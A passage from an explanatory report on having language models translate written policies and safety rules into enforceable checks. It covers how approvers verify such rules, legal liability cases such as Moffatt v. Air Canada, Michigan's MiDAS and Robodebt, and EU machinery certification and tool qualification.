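When participants had to work out the test results themselves, accuracy was 64%, which isn't reliably better than 40% in such a small study. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting up from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3 instead of 0, while everyone who was shown 0 accepted it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the error if the assistant had proposed 3. If the user gives a wrong answer, the assistant removes the correct program.

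Prasad and colleagues built PICK, a tool that chooses its examples more systematically. A model writes several candidate rules, and the tool computes cases that some candidates accept and others reject. The user accepts or rejects each case, and PICK drops any candidate that disagrees with the user twice.

They tested it on regular expressions, which are formal patterns for text, with 50 people in each group. One group chose directly from a list of four candidates. The other two groups judged cases, either with the list visible or without it. These are the percentages who got each task right:

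| Task | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The dates task is the most relevant to approvers, because none of the four candidates was correct and people should have rejected them all. Only about a quarter of those who read the patterns did so, compared with around two-thirds of those who judged cases. This may slightly overstate PICK's benefit, since careless answers can also eliminate every candidate. The improvement on variable names was small enough that it could be due to chance.

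Thirteen people in the group that chose from the list said they regularly used regular expressions. None of them got both the first task and the dates task right.

PICK also made people more accurate with access-control policies, which are closer to the bank's rules. With temporal logic, it let novices match people trained in the subject.

For the transfer cap, a useful case would be a customer who has moved $30,000, had a $25,000 transfer refused and now asks to move $5,000. A compliance officer doesn't need to read any Dogwood to say whether the $5,000 transfer should go through. The question is about the bank's policy, which is the officer's subject, so it is much fairer to hold the officer accountable for the answer.

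Generating such cases for Dogwood would take some work because PICK relies on software that calculates exactly where two rules differ, and Cedar's analysis tools can't handle Dogwood's conditions about the past. A pipeline could instead run two candidate rules on many sample sequences of transfers and pick out those where the two give different results. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a related method for temporal logic. Users label example sequences as acceptable or not and answer plain-language questions when they can, and each label eliminates every formula that doesn't fit it.

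### Describing differences and asking about ambiguity

The evidence for English descriptions is weaker. Neither the indented text in the robot experiment nor the comments in the Python experiment made people more accurate overall. A description of the whole rule gives the approver another text to compare, and it may leave out the condition that matters.

Describing the difference between two rules might work better. An officer who reads "This version counts refused transfers and that one doesn't" knows exactly what to decide. Siu and colleagues suggest countering the lean towards approval by asking people which of several rules is valid, instead of whether a particular rule is, but they didn't test this. In the experiment with regular expressions, people did poorly when they had to choose from a bare list, so the description would have to make the difference clear.

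Lahiri argues that tools should ask questions where the instruction is most likely to be ambiguous. For example, "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. One sign of ambiguity is that different models write programs that behave differently from the same instruction. The main evidence that such questions help is again the study by Fakhoury and colleagues, whose test cases targeted such disagreements.

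But a tool that looks for disagreement won't find an ambiguity if the model always produces the same reading. If every candidate counts refused transfers, the tool won't flag the $5,000 case. Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models, or altering a candidate to include a mistake people are known to make.

AWS has already published much of what a tool would need to do this for Dogwood. Its advice to people who write policy documents lists common ambiguities. A limit of three transfers an hour might apply to each caller or to each account. A time window might slide with the clock or reset on a calendar date. "More than three" and "at least three" differ by one action. When a rule has one of these ambiguities, a pipeline could write both versions and prompt the rule owner to decide a case where they give different results.

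Prasad and colleagues warn that too many questions would exhaust the approver, so a pipeline should limit them to differences that matter. It should also let the approver say they don't know, as PICK does by letting users mark a case as "unsure" and move on. If the approver at the bank answers "unsure", the transfer cap should not take effect until the compliance team has decided what "transferred" means.

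## Who is legally liable when a translated rule does harm

Even a bank with a careful approval process will sometimes enforce the wrong rule. If a customer's rent payment bounces as a result, whether they get compensation depends on the type of legal claim. Some types don't require proof that anyone was careless.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss | Whoever made the promise, usually the deployer |
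| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care and a resulting loss | The deployer, and occasionally the model provider |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused an injury or property damage | The manufacturer, and sometimes the maker of a component |
| Claims against public bodies | An unlawful rule, or a decision that violated the claimant's rights | The agency, and sometimes its officials and contractors |

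One of the cases below concerns a chatbot's answer, and the rest concern rules that people coded. None involves a rule that a language model wrote, so applying them to the bank takes some inference.

### Promises and careless statements

A customer's simplest claim is usually for breach of contract. The passenger who lost an $800 fare because a model misplaced one condition of the airline's cancellation policy would have such a claim if the airline's terms entitled her to a refund. The airline would have broken its promise by refusing one, whoever wrote the rule. But under the contract she can sue only the airline, and only for what its terms promise.

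A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, but common-law courts, such as those in the US, the UK and Canada, are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is the kind most mistranslated business rules cause. The courts make an exception for some careless statements that people reasonably rely on.

Jake Moffatt relied on this exception in a claim against Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But Air Canada didn't give the discount after a trip, as explained on another page of its website that the chatbot's answer linked to.

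In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

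The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a policy engine that refuses a transfer doesn't give the customer a statement to rely on. Still, under the tribunal's reasoning, a firm would struggle to defend itself by pointing to a correct written policy if its software gave customers different information.

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law covers AI in general and doesn't mention translated rules, but it would stop a bank from arguing that the model acted on its own.

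### Claims against public bodies

People who lose government benefits can sometimes challenge the rule itself as well as the decision in their own case. Brown, Richardson and colleagues review a decade of such US lawsuits in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. Many relied on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes something away. Some claimants won because the state hadn't explained why it cut their benefits, and others because it kept the formula secret.

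In Idaho, the formula that set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities was itself flawed. The state had built it from only 733 of 3,512 records and failed to update it each year. A court found the results so unreliable that they were arbitrary. Brown and colleagues point out that winning such a case can still bring only temporary relief, usually after a long delay.

### Arkansas: an error in the code

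For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care each disabled person on Medicaid needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm. The algorithm, described in the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), used answers from a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, and the state set the hours for each tier. Nurses couldn't move anyone to a different tier. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

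The coding error came to light in a separate federal case. A lawyer asked Brant Fries, a professor who had helped develop the algorithm, to work out the correct category for one of the claimants, Ethel Jacobs. The state's lawyer then admitted that the system had used the wrong calculation. The software vendor had installed a version that didn't account for diabetes, and had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that these errors reduced care for hundreds of people.

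The vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its mistake. It defended the version without diabetes, which New York also used. Fries called the choice between versions marginal. Ordinary appeals did little to expose either problem. At one point, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

Yet the main court rulings were about what the state had told people, not about the coding errors. The federal court ordered the state to give people specific reasons for their cuts. The state courts considered whether the department had failed to tell the public about the algorithm before adopting it, the same kind of failure that Citron identified in Colorado. The department's official notice had discussed merging two programmes and raising a pay rate, but not the new method. In its letter to recipients, the department promised that they would "continue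 to receive the same services".

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting Ledgerwood and six others. The following May, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule allowing its use. The department issued an emergency rule the same week. A court blocked that too, so the department adopted an amended version through the ordinary procedure. By the time the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the new rule was in place and the trial court had lifted its ban.

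Ledgerwood's case led to a court order instead of compensation. The claimants had gone without food and sat in soiled clothes, and the Supreme Court said money damages weren't available for these injuries. They sued the department, not the vendor whose code was wrong. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports a later settlement of $460,000, including legal costs, but that case concerned a newer assessment system.

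### Michigan: an error in the instruction

Michigan began using MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud, in October 2013. The state's unemployment agency wrote the rules as decision trees, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded them. According to a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. If a person failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, MiDAS automatically classified the case as intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person said the mistake was innocent.

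The agency also had MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a period. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), if someone had earned money during a quarter but truthfully reported no income for one week of it, the system found fraud. Khadija Cole's file showed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. Patti Jo Cahoo, who hadn't answered her questionnaire, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

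*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in under two years. In a review of over 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93% turned out to be wrong.

Michigan's rules went through two translations. The agency turned the law on fraud, which required intent, into decision trees that ignored intent. FAST then turned the trees into software. The court record suggests that the software largely followed the trees, so someone needed to check the trees against the law, because checking the code against the trees would have found little wrong.

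### Can a contractor blame its instructions?

Cahoo and others sued the agency's officials and contractors under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law. It applies to any "person" who, acting with state authority, causes someone to lose a constitutional right. FAST argued that MiDAS was not a person. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already rejected this argument in 2019, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself".

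FAST's better argument was that it had only coded what the agency told it to. In his December 2020 opinion, Judge David Lawson compared this to the defence of "just following orders" and wrote that there had been many reasons to question the agency's orders.

His March 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* considered causation in more detail. FAST could be liable if the harm wouldn't have happened without its work and the agency's wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result. Lawson conceded that FAST may have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST's employees had attended development meetings, and the company had promised that the system would comply with state and federal law. He also rejected FAST's claim that it had acted in good faith, because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

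The other contractor, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency and managed the project but didn't write any of the code. CSG had recommended spreading earnings evenly, and the agency had relied on its expertise to draw up specifications that called for decisions "without staff intervention". The agency ignored CSG's advice to have an examiner review the system's recommendations and to make clear that the questionnaire was about fraud. Lawson still found enough evidence to let the claim against CSG continue, because it was natural for an agency to follow its expert's recommendations.

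Lawson contrasted both companies with a contractor in an earlier case. That contractor had reported doctors to Michigan's licensing department, as its contract required, and wasn't liable because it had no influence over the department's decision to suspend them.

A model provider falls between these examples. It has no staff in the customer's meetings and usually doesn't see the law behind the instruction, so it has less reason than FAST to know that the instruction is unlawful. But its model may do some of the interpreting that Michigan's agency did itself. If an agency gave a model the statute and asked for enforceable rules, the provider couldn't argue that it had merely coded the agency's decision trees.

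### Who paid in Michigan

The contractors settled in 2024, one for $120,000 and the other for $60,000, according to Gilman, so the court never decided whether they were liable. The system cost the state $47 million. Lawson had refused to let the claimants represent everyone MiDAS had accused, so the contractors had to settle with only four people. The settlements might have been much larger with tens of thousands of claimants.

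The Sixth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) gave two senior officials qualified immunity, which protects officials from liability unless they violate a clearly established right. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case clearly showed that this procedure was inadequate. Private contractors don't have this immunity, so they can be easier to sue than the officials who gave them their orders.

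Most of the money came from the state, which refunded $20.8 million in 2017. In a separate class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, the state supreme court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. A few months later, the attorney general agreed to settle for $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). The Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), by which time some claimants had waited a decade. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of claimants at about 3,000, which works out to roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

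### Robodebt: correct arithmetic, unlawful rule

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared people's benefits with their tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records showed only annual income. If a person didn't supply better evidence, the scheme divided the annual figure into equal fortnightly amounts.

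Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that income is A$500 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The software calculated the average correctly, but the law didn't allow the government to establish a debt that way.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it might be unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in Amato v. Commonwealth, a case about one woman's debt, that it had no proper basis for demanding the money.

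A class action followed, and the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to return the money it had collected and to pay another A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the claimants' lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to challenge the first settlement.

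The claimants had argued both negligence and unjust enrichment, which allows people to recover money that someone else has no right to keep. Unjust enrichment suits cases where a rule wrongly takes money, because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. It wouldn't help the bank's customer, since the bank blocked a transfer but didn't keep the $5,000.

| Case | Faulty rule | Where the fault arose | Main payments |
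|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Ignored diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy | The vendor's software | $460,000, in a later case about a newer system |
| Michigan | Treated silence as fraud and spread earnings evenly | The agency's instructions | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement from the state; $180,000 from contractors |
| Robodebt | Averaged annual income across fortnights | The government's instructions | A$751 million in refunds, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million |

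### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) extends this to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that go on the market after that date.

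The directive's main limit is the type of harm it covers. An individual can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination on their own, so a person can't use it to claim for a refused refund or a bounced rent payment, even if the software is defective.

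A mistranslated safety rule is different. Suppose an infusion pump enforces a dose limit that a model got wrong, and a patient is injured. The patient must show that the pump was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer is liable if it supplied the rule. If the hospital translated its own manual and loaded the rule without the manufacturer's involvement, the hospital might be liable instead, because the directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. (Machinery law imposes separate duties before a robot goes on sale.)

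The model provider's position is less clear. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a component can be software or a digital service. If the pump calls the model to write rules while treating patients, the model looks like a component. If the manufacturer used the model only once, during development, the model looks more like a tool for making the pump, and the provider would argue that only the finished rule is part of the pump.

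A component maker has a defence if the defect resulted from the product manufacturer's instructions. FAST wanted much the same defence in Michigan. When a model translates a manufacturer's instruction into a rule, the model's provider could argue that an ambiguous instruction caused the defect. The manufacturer could reply that the model should have flagged the ambiguity.

Under the directive, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a patient has shown that a claim is plausible. This evidence might include the original instruction, the generated rule and the record of its approval. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of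 these presumptions.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never saved a rule written at run time may avoid the penalty for withholding it. The patient would then have to rely on the less certain presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with other kinds of harm. In fault-based claims, it would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's failure had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss still depend mainly on each country's rules on contract and fault, so a bank customer in Paris and one in Dublin could face different obstacles.

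### What model providers promise

FAST had promised that its system would comply with the law, and the promise counted against it in court. Model providers promise much less in their standard terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms made customers responsible for checking whether the output suited their purpose. Both companies generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. AWS's customer agreement has a similar limit, based on payments for the service that caused the problem.

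OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to defend business customers against some claims that the output infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither offered the same protection against claims that the output was wrong. The difference makes commercial sense, since a provider can't predict what a mistranslated rule will cost. A faulty refund limit might cost a shop a few hundred dollars and an airline millions.

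These terms bind the bank, but not its customers, who never agreed to them. A customer could sue the model provider for negligence, but would have to show that the provider owed a duty of care to someone it had no dealings with. The EU's directive prevents companies from using contract terms to limit their liability to an injured person, so such terms wouldn't protect the pump's manufacturer from a claim by the patient.

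### Taking the transfer cap to court

Suppose the refused $5,000 transfer cost the bank's customer a $35 fee for the bounced payment and a $100 late charge from the landlord. The customer's best claim is against the bank, under the account contract. If the bank is in the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act would probably help too, because it generally makes a bank liable for damage caused by failing to make a transfer that a customer properly requested, subject to the terms of the account.

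The result would depend on those terms. If they repeat the compliance team's sentence, a court would have to decide what "transferred" means. Courts often interpret an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it. Even with the $5,000 included, only $35,000 would have moved, so the customer would have a good chance of winning. AWS calls counting attempts the safer reading for a cap, but that reading could make the bank more likely to lose in court.

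The claim would fail if the terms clearly stated that refused requests count toward the limit. It would probably also fail if the terms allowed the bank to decline any transfer it considered risky. If the terms didn't mention a limit, the bank would need another right to refuse. The bank could also argue that the customer should have paid the rent from another account.

Negligence would be harder to prove because the loss is purely financial and a sensible compliance officer could have chosen to count attempts. The customer would have a better argument if the bank's AI agent had told them $20,000 was left under the cap just before the system refused the $5,000. As in Moffatt's case, that would be a careless statement by the bank's software, and the customer might have relied on it instead of making other arrangements.

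A claim against AWS would almost certainly fail. AWS made no promise to the customer and probably owed no duty of care for this kind of loss. The due process arguments from Michigan wouldn't work against either company, because they apply to the state and those acting for it.

The bank would also struggle to recover the money from AWS. It would have to show that AWS broke a promise, but AWS had left the bank to decide whether the rule matched the document and had warned that the wording was ambiguous. The bank would probably just pay a single claim of $135. If 2,000 customers lost the same amount and sued together, the claims would come to $270,000. Even if the bank won against AWS, the standard terms would limit what it could recover to a year's payments for the service.

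## Certifying robots that follow model-written safety rules

Courts usually look at a rule after it has caused harm. If a machine could injure someone, EU law also requires a company to vouch for its safety before anyone uses it.

Suppose a company builds robot arms that lift crates onto conveyors. Its safety manual contains this rule: "The arm must stop when anyone comes within 2 metres." A model translates the rule into a check on the distance between the person and the arm's base. But the arm can reach 1.3 metres from its base, so it can keep moving when its gripper is only 0.8 metres from someone standing 2.1 metres from the base. The rule doesn't specify where to measure from, although a safety engineer would almost certainly measure from the nearest moving part.

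### What a certificate covers

From 20 January 2027, most machines that go on sale in the EU will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive.

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which must cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. It removes the hazards it can, adds protection against the rest, and collects the evidence in a technical file. It signs a declaration that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, then attaches the CE mark. The manufacturer assumes responsibility for the machine's compliance by drawing up the declaration.

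For most machines, no outsider checks this work before the sale. Some riskier categories need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. It might examine a representative machine and issue a certificate. The manufacturer then declares that every other unit matches, still under its "sole responsibility". The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that the manufacturer is best placed to assess the machine because it knows the design and production process in detail.

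The manufacturer is whoever makes the machine, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer. A robot arm on its own usually doesn't count as a finished machine, because it can't do a specific job until someone adds a gripper and a program. The packing cell's manufacturer is therefore the company that built the cell, even if it bought the arm from someone else.

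These procedures assume that the safety rules are fixed when the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer has to set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment, and include the safety software's code in the technical file if the authorities need it to check compliance. Software updates can fit into this system if the manufacturer foresees them and assesses their risks in advance. It is much harder to assess rules that a model will later write from instructions nobody has given yet.

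### Turning safety text into robot rules

Researchers have built systems that do this kind of translation, though only in simulation. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) converts laboratory safety text into checks on a robot's next action. One example is a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in many bleaches, because the mixture releases chlorine gas.

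A model reads the sentence and fills in a form with six fields: the type of hazard, the substances, the robot actions that trigger the check, the condition to test, the severity and the response. An ordinary program uses the form to pick a ready-made check from a library and adjust its settings. Before the robot pours anything, the check looks at what the destination container already holds, then allows, changes or blocks the action. The program rejects a form if the library has no check for it.

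The researchers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and other sources, then reworded them to produce 812 examples for tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They tested the results by replaying 100 simulated scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Checks based on the model's forms caught 41 of the 70, while checks based on forms labelled by people caught 54.

Translation errors therefore account for 13 of the misses. The other 16 scenarios involved hazards the library had no check for, such as reactions that give off heat, so even a perfect translation would have missed them. The model's checks also raised seven false alarms, compared with four for the human labels.

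The paper's abstract reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% figure is for the same model before tuning, not for an unguarded robot, though the abstract is easy to misread that way. A simple pattern-matching program did better than the untuned model, at 34.2%.

In a separate pouring test designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A filter that only limits the arm's position and speed achieved most of this reduction by itself, cutting violations to 0.9. That filter doesn't depend on the model's translation of any safety text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish safety in a real laboratory.

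Traffic law is another source of rules for machines. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model several generations old, translate 20 German rules about solid white lines into Prolog. They prompted the model to work out who must do what, describe the road scene, write the logic, and present the result with a short explanation. The model translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 when it worked from examples without these steps. With only 20 rules, that difference could be due to chance.

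Every method failed on a rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. None captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban. Other translations were faithful but incomplete. The model often turned a phrase such as "safe distance" into a condition called "safe_distance" without giving a number. Whoever programs the car's sensors would later have to choose the number, and would therefore do part of the interpretation.

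In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. In their simulation, a robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, and a rule normally banned it from the centre cell. People wrote the rules in a formal logic, so the study didn't test machine translation. The robot predicted the result of each push and discarded any plan that would break the rules.

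The robot kept the whole cube out of the centre in about 65% of 400 runs, compared with 11% for a robot that ignored the rules. Most of the remaining violations came from errors in predicting or perceiving the cube's position. A robot that received the true position complied 93% of the time. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin raised the first robot's compliance to 88.7%.

But those figures depend on what it means for the cube to be in the centre cell. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs in four ways:

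| What must stay out of the centre cell | When it must stay out | Runs that complied |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint | Whenever the cube is at rest | 97.8% |
| The cube's midpoint | Along the whole path | 94.8% |
| The whole cube | Whenever the cube is at rest | 83.3% |
| The whole cube | Along the whole path | 65.5% |

The highest and lowest scores are 32.3 percentage points apart, although the robot did the same thing each time. A manufacturer could use these runs as evidence that the robot almost always complies or that it often doesn't. Waldner and colleagues recommend specifying in each rule the exact measurement its drafters intended. For the packing cell, that would mean stating that the 2 metres are measured from the person to the nearest moving part.

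### Which rules need an independent assessment

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". When such systems are built into a machine, the body must still examine them, but not the rest of the machine.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A camera system that keeps learning to recognise people while it works would presumably qualify. A rule that a model wrote once, before the sale, probably wouldn't, because it doesn't change. A machine with a built-in model that writes new rules on request is harder to classify, because its behaviour changes with every new rule even if the model stays the same. The text doesn't settle this case, but counting such a machine as self-evolving seems better to me, since the assessment is meant to deal with behaviour that nobody could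 examine in advance.

The regulation also prohibits such a system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that people be able to correct it at any time. Its manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

A broader requirement is that control systems must be able to log every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale and keep the log for five years. If a new 2-metre rule counts as safety software, which seems likely, the log would show when the rule was uploaded, but not necessarily the sentence it came from. Both kinds of log exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, so it is unclear whether an injured worker could use them in court.

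### When a change creates a new manufacturer

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects. They have to assess it again and sign a new declaration. A change to the software can be enough, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine goes on the market or into use.
2. The original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
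3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition excludes many software changes. A new rule could make a machine more dangerous without calling for a new guard, for example if the obvious remedy is to delete the rule. Importers and distributors face a stricter test: they take on a manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. Consumers who modify a machine for their own use don't take on these duties.

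The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent the machine and its operators from changing its settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. "Operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts or maintains the machine, so it would normally cover a factory technician who types in a new rule.

The regulation exempts machines designed specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A robot that a hospital laboratory installs permanently for routine blood tests wouldn't qualify.

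### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for some of these machines. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an independent assessment of that product. A self-evolving safety system in a robot would generally meet that test. A fixed rule that a model drafted during development wouldn't, because the finished machine doesn't contain the model.

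In July 2026 the European Union changed this arrangement with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

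KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and was long contentious. Its main benefit for manufacturers is that they should no longer need separate assessments under two laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the amendment's effect on safety will depend on what the Commission writes.

Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers may therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation without the additional AI requirements. This is at most a small step back, because the same amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements, according to the amendment text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. But EUROGIP reported in August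 that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation itself.

### The industrial robot standard

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set general requirements, and technical standards supply the detail. Standards are voluntary, but if the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

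The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine robots with other equipment into working cells. The new edition specifies safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

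That guidance includes a method for calculating the minimum distance between a person and a moving robot. In simplified form, this distance is the sum of how far the person walks before the robot stops, how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and how far it moves while braking. Engineers then add allowances for measurement errors and for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor.

Suppose the packing cell takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm needs another 0.4 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that half second. The arm moves 0.15 metres before braking and, if it slows steadily, 0.3 metres while braking. The minimum distance is therefore 1.25 metres before allowances.

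A distance of 2 metres leaves a reasonable margin when measured from the nearest moving part. But under the model's rule, the arm begins to stop only when the person is 2 metres from its base. The gripper may then be 0.7 metres from the person, and the arm could hit them before it stops. An integrator who did this calculation from the risk assessment would probably notice the problem, but one who only compared the code with the sentence might not, because both contain the number 2.

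### When a tool needs evidence of its own

Engineers have long used software to write and check other software. Several safety standards require tool qualification, which means evidence that a development tool is reliable enough for the job. How much evidence they require depends on what a fault in the tool could cause and whether anyone would catch it.

| Standard | Main use | Little or no evidence needed | Most evidence needed |
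|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | The tool's output can't affect the running software, as with a text editor | The tool's output contributes to the running software, as with a compiler |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | A fault in the tool can't affect safety, or other checks would very probably catch it | A fault could affect safety and might well go unnoticed |
| DO-330 | Aircraft software | People fully verify the tool's output | Unverified output becomes part of the most critical software |

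ISO 26262 explicitly ties the amount of qualification a software tool needs to checking elsewhere in the process. Engineers first ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, they judge how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the error. The same code generator might need no qualification at a company that tests all its output thoroughly, but extensive qualification at one that tests very little.

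DO-330 applies when a tool replaces or reduces a step in the development process and nobody verifies its output. At the most demanding of its five levels, the tool's developer has to document the tool about as rigorously as the most critical aircraft software.

IEC 61508, the most relevant of the three to machinery, classifies a tool mainly by whether its output can end up in the safety system. A model that drafts safety rules would fall into the strictest class even if engineers read every line. But if the evidence for a tool is missing, the standard allows engineers to control its faults by other effective measures, which could include thorough verification of the rules.

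### Could a general-purpose model qualify?

For its strictest class of software tools, IEC 61508 requires documentation that clearly defines how the tool behaves and evidence that the tool conforms to it. A compiler can meet this requirement, but no document defines which rule a language model should produce from "within 2 metres", so a tester has to decide which rule is correct for each sentence.

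A company could test a model on many sentences that have agreed answers. If the model made no mistakes on 300 of them, the company could be 95% confident that the model's error rate on similar sentences was below 1%. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 sentences without a mistake. But GPT-4.1 got a quarter of the traffic rules wrong, and Habib and colleagues found errors in about 4% of their translated access rules. Newer models are probably better, but the test sentences would also have to resemble the sentences the customer will use, which the company hasn't seen.

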